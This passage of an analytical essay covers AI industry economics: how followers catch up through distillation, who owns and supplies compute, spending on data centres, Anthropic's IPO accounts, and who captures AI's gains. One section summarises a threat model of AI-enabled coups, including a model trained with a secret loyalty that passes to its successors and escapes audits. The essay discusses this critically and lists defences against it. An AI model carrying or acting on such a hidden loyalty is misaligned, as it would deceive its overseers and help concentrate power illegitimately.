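Norrland can close some of these routes, but it usually has to give something up. If it stops publishing, competitors learn less, but so do outside researchers who might have improved its methods. Selling a new model only to selected customers delays distillation, because competitors can't collect answers from a model they can't use, but it also delays revenue. Letting only its own researchers use the model for a while gives Norrland a head start on the next one.

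Norrland would keep some of its lead even if it published everything. To reason well, a model usually has to learn by trial and error in many practice environments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that imitating a stronger model can't fully replace this, so a follower still has to build the environments and learn to run the training. It also has to find out which borrowed methods work on its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't give them most of what they need.

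Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report to protect knowledge of how to speed up research. METR quotes the company's aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish gave a safety reason as well as a commercial one, saying that faster rivals would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called the decision a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still assessing it. Both are reasons to hide the same facts, so an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

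METR replied that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. The blogger thezvi wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Brinsa objects to the delay. He argues that if each model helps to build the next, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure, and Anthropic could pull further ahead of both its competitors and the people assessing its risks.

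Anthropic's worry is reasonable, given how quickly others followed o1 with so little information. But competitors can already learn from the published part of the report that AI can probably help a laboratory double its pace. Knowing this is possible helps them, as Bannister's mile helped other runners, even if the method is redacted. McCandlish's argument also counts against publishing the evidence, but it gives Anthropic much less reason to withhold the full report from a legislature or regulator that could read it in confidence.

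### When followers have AI researchers too

Faster research could shorten the lag between a leader and its rivals. If AI is stronger at engineering than at judgement, as Kirgis and colleagues' case studies suggest, it is better suited to copying an advance than to making one. Copying takes less judgement because someone else has already shown which idea was worth pursuing. The copying company can also aim for the leader's published scores. If Norrland sells its best model, its competitors can use that model to catch up.

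Epoch AI expects the opposite effect, in which the leading companies pull away, to matter more in the next few years. These companies can use more copies of the best models for their own research, so their lead could grow even if their advantage in compute stayed the same. Some delays also don't shrink when the research gets faster. If a follower always needs three months to train a model, a faster leader gains more ground in that time.

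The measured lags don't yet settle the question. The average lag for open models rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell over roughly the same period. Neither series could reflect much of the acceleration that METR found, because it shows up most clearly in models that Anthropic's competitors couldn't test, rent or distil.

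For now, followers will more likely stay several months behind the leaders' public models and fall further behind their private ones. That depends on the leaders continuing to use their best models internally before selling them. A company that needed money might release its best model sooner, and competitors could then use it to do their own AI research, limited mainly by how many copies they could afford to run.

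## Who holds the compute and what it buys

A competitor with a copy of Norrland's weights would still need chips to run them, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. A server can handle many requests together, but each one uses capacity that nobody else can use while it runs. If a good model leaks or its developer gives it away, the model is no longer scarce, and the machines that run it may become the more valuable asset.

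### What a stock of chips can do

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes some calculation. Suppose Norrland's chips can produce 10 million tokens a second with its current model. Norrland can then run 100,000 copies that each write 100 tokens a second. It could instead run copies that each write 1,000 tokens a second, but at most 10,000 of them, and probably fewer, since chips usually work less efficiently when they serve fewer copies at higher speed.

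Longer reasoning uses the same capacity. A copy that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about as much as ten copies that write 5,000 each. With a fixed number of chips, Norrland has to trade off how many copies it runs, how fast they run and how long each one reasons.

A competitor with a weaker model can make up part of the difference with more machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe the exchange with a short formula:

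$$N = K \times C^{\gamma}$$

*N* is effective AI labour, *K* is the inference compute that runs it and *C* is the model's capability. The exponent *γ* sets how much a better model counts compared with more machines. They define *C* as $e^{\text{ECI}}$ and put *γ* at about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point then multiplies AI labour by between $e^{0.15}$ and $e^{0.3}$, which is 1.16 to 1.35. (The earlier figure of 15% to 30% is the same estimate before compounding.) For a larger gap, the multipliers compound:

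| Follower's gap in ECI points | Compute needed to match the leader, if γ is 0.15 | If γ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 times as much | 1.35 times |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 10 | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 20 | 20 times | 400 times |

At the recent pace of progress, a 5-point lead is equivalent to about four months. A competitor 5 points behind Norrland could match Norrland's AI labour by using roughly 2 to 4.5 times as many machines, which would be expensive but possible for a rich company. Hardly anyone could afford enough machines to make up a 20-point gap. By the same formula, ten times the compute is worth between 8 and 15 points.

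The range for *γ* is uncertain because it rests partly on a 2023 study that Cunningham and colleagues describe as out of date. The formula also assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower ability, which isn't true of a problem that no copy can solve.

### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, based on how many simple calculations each can perform per second. The conversion is rough because a chip that does well on one job may do worse on another. By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

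Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share consists of TPUs, chips it designed itself. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

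These figures imply that all Chinese companies together own less than the remaining 29%, since that share also covers xAI, smaller American cloud companies and many other buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and classifies owners by where they are based, not by where their chips are. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing capacity in other countries.

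Owning chips and using them are also different things. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
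| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly two-fifths of the world total. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 total to serve customers and the rest for research and training. So even the largest user can't put all its machines into building the next model.

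OpenAI had almost 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If both devoted the same share of their compute to AI labour, that advantage would be worth between 1 and 2.5 ECI points under the formula, which a single good model release could cancel.

Renting computing power lets a laboratory grow very fast. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, which would have been very hard if it had built every data centre itself. But the supplier may also be a competitor. Google supplies Anthropic while running Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents machines to both Anthropic and Google. A long contract protects the laboratory until it expires. The supplier can then charge more or keep the chips for its own models. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would reduce that risk.

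Ownership of the largest new sites is often divided further. Meta has committed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana, and will then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. In Ohio, the PORTS-Pike campus will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, with up to $105 billion of credit support from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If an AI improved itself there, it would be running on a leased campus and using machines whose financing depended partly on the company that sold the chips.

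### Who controls the supply

Nvidia can influence the race without owning many of the chips that run AI, because it sells them to nearly everyone else. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier. Its gross margin was about 75%, so customers paid roughly four times what the goods cost Nvidia to supply. Nvidia depends on companies such as TSMC, which manufactures its processors, and on the makers of memory chips. It has promised its suppliers $390 billion for future parts and manufacturing capacity. A competitor that designed an equally good chip would still need a manufacturer, and Nvidia has already reserved much of the available capacity.

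Ownership also seems to be spreading, judging by Nvidia's sales. Its revenue from the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year, but its revenue from all other data-centre customers nearly tripled, so the largest companies' share of its data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. These figures exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, though, and some smaller owners rent their machines to the largest companies. Microsoft, for instance, serves some of its own customers with capacity it rents from smaller cloud companies.

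Governments also control supply. American export rules forbid companies to sell or ship the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms, but don't stop those firms from using such chips remotely, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* explains. Chinese companies have also bought chips from Huawei and weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the rules. The rules therefore restrict ownership more than use. In a crisis, a cloud provider can cut off remote access overnight, which is easier than taking back chips already delivered.

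The controls may affect companies' ability to run models more than the lag between models suggests. Suppose a company has a tenth of the leader's inference compute and a model 8 points worse than the leader's, as the best open-weight models were in May 2026. By the formula, it has between 1/110 and 1/33 of the leader's AI labour. It could sell a good chatbot and still fall far behind in a contest where AI did most of the research.

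### What was scarce in late 2026

The money going into data centres is enormous. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the companies' own forecasts of capital spending for 2026, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives their free cash flow (what remained after that spending) for the third quarter:

| Company | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
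|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times what the four spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Most of the money goes to AI, though some pays for warehouses and other ordinary business. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta, expects to spend another $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year (IBTimes Australia, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*).

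Even these companies couldn't buy everything they wanted. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that demand for its products still exceeded supply. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but a shortage would also explain its 75% margin. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity to it.

Memory chips were a large part of the problem. A running model's weights have to sit in fast memory close to the processor, and every copy needs more memory for the text it is working on. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose by $111 billion in three months, which it attributed mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Earlier in the year, Meta had raised its spending forecast and blamed more expensive components. When memory prices rise, part of the extra spending covers the higher prices and adds no computing power.

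Electricity was short as well. Cooling and other equipment typically make a data centre draw about twice as much power as its chips alone. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. Because chips improved, OpenAI got 17 times the computing power from a little over nine times the electricity, or almost twice as much per watt. Companies still have to build the sites and connect them to the grid, and many neighbours object. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition helped to stop in the first three months of 2026.

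Delays like these can help whoever already has machines. Grace Peters argues in an Arabic-language column, *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, that existing data centres become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A moratorium meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from newcomers.

Capital had become tighter, but this had not yet stopped the expansion. The rating agency Moody's estimated in November that six large American builders of data centres would spend about $800 billion in 2026, compared with the $644 billion their businesses generated after dividends in the year to June. UDN's *科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元！穆迪示警貸款機構風險升高*, which summarises the report, adds that Moody's thinks most of these companies can borrow more. Moody's expects smaller cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside finance to have trouble first. It also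 expects a shortage of chips and limited power to make American data centres slower and more expensive to build in 2027.

There is much less evidence about data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data. They suggest that better filtering of old text is probably a one-time gain, while laboratories may be able to keep making new practice tasks for training, perhaps with AI's help. METR's findings at Anthropic don't suggest that a data shortage would soon stop progress. Skilled researchers are expensive, but the leading laboratories had still doubled or tripled their staff each year. In late 2026, then, chips, memory and power were the clearest limits, and capital was a limit mainly for companies that couldn't fund their own spending.

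### From revenue to chips and back

A better model brings Norrland more customers and makes investors willing to lend it more. Norrland spends the money on chips and data, which help it train an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues call this second loop an economic feedback loop. It can raise capability even if researchers never find a better algorithm, because more training compute alone improves the model.

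They combine this loop with the software loop, in which better models speed up the research that improves them. Progress then accelerates if

$$\underbrace{S}_{\text{software loop}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})}_{\text{money for training compute and data}} + \underbrace{Q}_{\text{money for research compute}} > 1$$

*S* is the product of the three terms in the software loop, and *Y* is the laboratory's budget. $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ is the percentage by which the budget grows when capability rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ and $\varepsilon_{C,D}$ are the percentages by which capability grows when training compute and data, respectively, rise by 1%. *Q* covers the compute that Norrland buys for experiments and for running AI researchers. Because the loops add up, two loops together can keep progress accelerating even if each would die out alone.

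Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the economic part, but their figures can be used for a crude estimate. Laboratories' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the best models have gained about 15 ECI points a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 7.6%, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.073. Multiplying this by 6.5, their value for capability's response to training compute, gives about 0.48. Adding the software loop, which is about 0.56 on their figures, brings the total to 1.04, without counting data or research compute.

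The calculation shows that a software loop well below its own threshold doesn't rule out acceleration, as long as money keeps buying more machines. It doesn't establish that the threshold has been crossed. The 0.56 relies on engineers' flattering reports of their own productivity, and revenue also grows when people find uses for existing models. The calculation also assumes that twice the money buys twice the chips. That is roughly true for one laboratory, but if every laboratory doubles its budget in the same year, much of the money will go into higher prices.

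The economic loop is slower than the software loop. Norrland can put a better training method into its next model within months. To turn the same improvement into chips, it has to sell the model, raise money against the sales, order hardware, and find a building and power for it. Nvidia's largest customers took only about a month to put its newest systems to use, but buildings and power take years. That is why Meta won't start renting its Texas and Louisiana sites until 2028 and 2029.

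A laboratory can increase its compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking over existing machines. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and much of the compute it rents would otherwise have gone to somebody else. But Epoch AI points out that this can't continue indefinitely. If the five leading laboratories kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total grew 3.3-fold, they would be using all of it in less than five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips.

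Producing chips faster would require much more money. The four largest spenders have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year since 2024. At that rate, they would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current annual US economic output. That growth would have to slow unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

Investors could stop the loop sooner. In a November survey of fund managers by Bank of America, 52% expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital spending. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, the PYMNTS article that reports these results, also describes PYMNTS's own survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, conducted between May and July. None of them planned to cut their AI budgets.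 The executives, whose companies buy AI, seem more confident than the fund managers, though they answered months earlier. Because laboratories still pay for much of their compute with investors' money, a loss of investor confidence could slow them down even while their models were improving and their sales were growing.

### Cheaper models and smaller owners

Large owners of compute may have a smaller advantage than their spending suggests, because running a model keeps getting cheaper. Meta told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that gain comes entirely from better software, the same chips will run ten times as many copies. If costs fall fourfold each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a job that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 16 in three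 years. A university or a hospital could then own enough hardware for work that now requires a contract with a cloud company.

Cheaper running costs weaken the advantage of the largest compute owners on any fixed task, but not in a race, because their own chips benefit from the same savings. Users have also spent the savings on more AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so the lower costs haven't yet made chips plentiful.

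Open-weight models let a customer do without Norrland if a model a few months behind is good enough, but the customer still needs somewhere to run it. The big cloud companies rent out machines for open models as well as closed ones, so Norrland may lose a sale to a free model while Amazon gains a customer. To avoid both companies, the customer needs a model small enough to run on its own hardware.

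Anthropic's progress is better evidence that compute isn't the only thing that matters. It used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and METR later found that its pace of progress had nearly doubled for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. This suggests that a laboratory doesn't need the most compute. But Anthropic still had over a million H100-equivalents, so its example doesn't suggest that a laboratory can manage with little.

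Peters argues that the largest cloud companies benefit both when compute is scarce, because they can charge more for it, and when it is plentiful, because their own AI products cost less to run. But a company that only rents out chips could be left with large debts and machines its customers no longer needed if efficiency rose faster than demand.

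## Who ends up with the gains

Suppose Norrland sells a model that saves an insurance company $40 on every claim it handles. Norrland charges $15 a claim and pays $8 of that to a cloud company, which spends some of it on Nvidia's chips. The insurer keeps $25. Then a competitor offers a similar model for $10, and Norrland has to match the price. Its model works as well as before, but Norrland now keeps $2 a claim after paying for compute, down from $7. Other insurers start using such models and cut their premiums to win customers, so much of the saving goes to policyholders.

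### Copying and the other assets

The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) why others often profit more from an invention than its inventor does. One of his cases is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into images of slices of the body. The British company EMI brought it to market in the early 1970s, and its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield later shared a Nobel Prize for inventing it. But hospitals needed training, support and repairs, and EMI had little experience providing them. Competitors such as General Electric already had the staff and customers, and they could take a scanner apart to see how it worked. EMI lost the lead within a few years and then left the business.

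Teece argued that an inventor's share depends largely on how easily others can copy the invention and on who controls the other assets needed to make money from it. Copying is hard if the knowledge is difficult to write down, or if patents or secrecy protect it. Norrland can keep its weights secret, but competitors can still gain some of the model's ability through Norrland's ideas, its staff and the model's answers. The best open-weight models were four to six months behind in May 2026. A lead that long can still be very profitable, but Norrland can't build a twenty-year business on one model as a drug company can on a patent.

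The other assets include chips, data centres, a sales force and customers' trust. Teece called an asset generic if the inventor can buy it on ordinary terms without adapting it to the invention, and he expected such assets to cause few problems. AI chips only partly fit this description. They can run any company's model, but they have been so scarce that the seller could charge about four times what they cost to supply. Norrland is in a weak position because it can't do without its supplier, even though the chips aren't made specially for it.

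Teece advised that when an invention is easy to copy and someone else holds a scarce asset, the inventor should secure that asset before imitators arrive. Anthropic is now trying to do this with compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is building dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity.

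### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, disclosed its finances in some detail in October 2026, when it published a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, citing the amended filing. Annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, but figures for part of a year usually don't have to be.

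More than half of that went to compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier, the company had spent twice its revenue on compute. The nine-month figures imply that it spent about another $9.8 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of that quarter's revenue.

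In that quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multiyear contracts. So when demand for Claude rose faster than Anthropic had planned, some of the benefit went to whoever had spare machines to rent. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, so it isn't a sign that the business is failing. The much larger net loss of about $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting effect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that investors can swap some of Anthropic's debt for shares, so the debt grew as the company became more valuable.

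Nvidia made very large profits while Anthropic, one of its most successful customers, roughly broke even. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's net income for the quarter that ended on October 25 as $65.3 billion, almost four times Anthropic's revenue for the quarter that ended in September. The comparison is a little unfair, because Nvidia sells to the whole industry and Anthropic is one laboratory in it.

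Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic as suppliers, resellers and shareholders, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both companies also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%.

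Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the company's seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares and kept around 239 million, including options. Its table shows the value of those holdings at the IPO price of $83 a share.

| Who receives it | What they receive | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of compute and infrastructure | Anthropic's spending, January to September 2026 | About $18.8 billion |
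| Anthropic | Operating result, January to September 2026 | A loss of about $1.3 billion |
| Amazon | Non-voting shares | About $161 billion |
| Google | Non-voting shares | About $147 billion |
| The seven founders together | Shares and options, before the cost of using the options | About $139 billion |

The first two rows are money that Anthropic has spent or lost, whereas the others depend on what investors think its future profits are worth. At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion, but they can keep it only if they sell before the price falls or Anthropic earns enough to justify the price. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also lists early employees among the winners. Investors who bought at $83 paid them for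 profits that Anthropic hasn't made yet.

Control of Anthropic is divided differently from the claim on its profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company that the founders set up, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule this trust if the employees side with them. So "the owner" of Claude could mean the founders, who direct the company, or the shareholders, who have most of the claim on its profits. Amazon has a larger claim on the profits than any founder but no ordinary vote on how Anthropic uses its models.

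### What users keep

Competition has quickly pushed down the price of any fixed level of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a test of general knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a roughly 280-fold drop. Epoch AI found in 2025 that such prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A company can therefore charge a high price for its best model only while cheaper models can't match it.

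The effect on a laboratory's total revenue is smaller, because customers switch to newer models and use more of them. Anthropic said that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter. If customers would have bought as much at the old prices, the lower prices and discounts reduced the increase by about a tenth.

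Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond the price they pay. If you would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and it costs $20, your surplus is $30. Many people use a free version, so their benefit doesn't appear in any company's sales. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the leading suppliers.

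People may not know what they would really accept, and the question was about giving up generative AI altogether. Losing one supplier would matter much less to them because they could switch to another, which is also why a single supplier can't charge anything like $98. The estimate fits William Nordhaus's (2004) calculation, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. His figure is an average over ordinary industries, where competitors had years to catch up, so it would be a poor guide if one laboratory got far ahead of all the others.

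It is less clear how much business customers gain. Their spending suggests that they find the models valuable. For every $100 that Anthropic's customers were spending a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even counting those who had left. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year before. Firms may be paying for experiments that don't work. Or the AI may work well but be available to all their competitors, so that they have to pass the savings on to their customers, as the insurers did. The firm's own profit stays flat in both cases, so profit figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

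### Selling the model or keeping it

Norrland could try to avoid all this by not selling its model. That would keep the model away from imitators, but Norrland would earn no money from it until it made something with it.

In a simple example, Norrland's new model would lead its rivals by 12 months if Norrland kept it secret and by four months if Norrland sold it. Norrland would earn $2 billion a month from sales while it led and $0.5 billion a month once rivals matched it. Selling would therefore bring in $12 billion over the first year, with $8 billion in the first four months and $4 billion in the next eight. Keeping the model secret would earn more that year only if Norrland could make more than $1 billion a month by using the model itself.

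Trading in financial markets looks like the easiest way to do that, since it needs few staff and no customers, but the size of the market limits the profits. When a trader buys a lot of something it thinks is cheap, the price rises and the bargain disappears. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, closed its most successful fund to outsiders in 1993 and has kept it fairly small ever since. Its secrecy has been very profitable, but the billions of dollars it makes a year would cover only a fraction of a leading laboratory's compute bill.

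Norrland could gain more from invention, but it would again need the other assets Teece describes. A good drug designed by a model still has to be made in a laboratory and tested in patients for several years, so Norrland would have to buy a drug company or share the profits with one. To use the model in every industry where it might be useful, Norrland would need assets in all of them. It is usually much quicker to sell access and let hospitals, banks and factories supply their own.

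Research on the next model is the use best suited to keeping a model secret, because Norrland already has the staff and chips for it. Serving customers would also take chips away from experiments. Keeping the model is the better choice if doing so speeds up research a lot and the gains build on each other, so that a few months' delay in selling leads to a much larger lead. Selling is better if the extra speed is modest, competitors would catch up soon anyway, or Norrland needs the revenue to buy its next chips.

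Anthropic's staff use new models for months before customers get them, but the company also sells its models widely. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, Anthropic sells its models mainly to fund research that might later be worth much more than the sales.

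Money alone wouldn't rule out a period of secrecy. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the IPO. That would have covered operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for a little over two years without any revenue. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors paid for that growth, and a company that stopped selling would have to persuade them that its secret research was worth more. Norrland could probably afford about a year of secrecy, but it would struggle to keep its best model to itself permanently.

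A company that sells access to its model may also be selling to developers who imitate it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* points out that developers who distil Claude, training their own models on its answers, pay for those answers. Anthropic earns money from these sales, but they help build products that will compete with Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from these developers.

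### When the gain is power

An owner that couldn't keep most of the money might still be able to use the model to take control of a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

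They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. Someone inside a laboratory could train a model with a secret loyalty that it keeps while working for the army or the government. If that model helps train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and the people who later check those models might find nothing wrong. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for designing weapons, planning campaigns and breaking into computers.

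The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace these people, governments and armies coming to rely on it, and the systems obeying whoever directs them. But armies tend to adopt new technology slowly, and a model can't occupy a parliament building without robots or soldiers. Other institutions will also have AI to defend themselves. The lags between companies support this last objection, because several have models of similar ability and none has had exclusive access for long. Still, a laboratory's staff may use much better models than the public does, and a president could demand access to every company's systems at once. Exclusive access also isn't needed in the secret-loyalty case, where one trusted model in a sensitive position could be enough.

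Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give several bodies access to the most powerful systems. These measures are worth taking even if a coup is unlikely, though sharing access makes it easier for dangerous abilities to leak.

A country might also dominate without a coup or a war. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also for Forethought, Davidson considers whether AI could let one country produce more than all other countries combined. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output. If its economy grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 5%, its share would reach half in a little over five years.

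Such a gap in growth rates would normally close as other countries copied the technology. Davidson's argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, because AI systems and robots can build more AI systems and robots. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 100 and 80, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its output. If the first starts out growing at 10% a year, the second starts at 8%. After nine years the first has reached 1,000 and the second only about 290, so the first country's lead has grown from 25% to 250% without either country interfering with the other.

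The example is extreme, because no economy can keep that up. A factory needs metal, land and electricity, and mines and power stations take years to build. Trade also spreads growth, because American companies earn more by selling AI abroad, which makes their foreign customers more productive. The leading country could forbid such sales, but other countries could respond in kind, and the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. A country that tried to outgrow everyone alone would first have to rebuild much of this supply chain at home. The forecast therefore holds only if factories grow fast as well as software, and if the leader can do without its trading partners or keep their cooperation while it pulls away. Neither condition seems close to being met, although the large American share of the world's compute gives the United States a head start.

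### If the second to arrive got nothing

Some models of the race to AGI assume that the winner takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) sets the payoff for finishing second at roughly zero, and assumes that if an unsafe AGI causes a catastrophe, both players suffer it equally. Under these assumptions, making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race.

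A stripped-down version of the model shows why. Let *V* be the prize for the first player to deploy AGI, *S* the second player's payoff, *p* the chance of catastrophe, *D* the harm it does to each player and *I* the cost of deployment. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, a player's expected payoffs are:

$$\text{going first: } (1-p)V - pD - I \qquad\qquad \text{going second: } (1-p)S - pD$$

The term $pD$ appears in both, so it makes no difference to which is larger. Going first is better whenever

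$$(1-p)(V - S) > I$$

Suppose the prize is 100, the second player gets nothing, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the harm is 300 and deployment costs 5. Going first is worth 70 − 90 − 5, or −25. Going second is worth −90. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but each will still try to be first. In this example they race for any prize above about 7, although deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above about 136. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the harm to 600 widens the region, because the upper end rises to about 264 while the lower end stays at about 7.

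The assumption that the second-place company gets nothing has been wrong in the AI market so far. Anthropic released its first Claude model after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, yet Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also own part of the competitor that beats it. If Anthropic reached AGI before Google did, Google would still hold its 13.4% stake in Anthropic and its contract to supply compute. The assumption would hold only if the winner had a decisive strategic advantage and was willing to use it to disarm its rivals or cancel their property rights.

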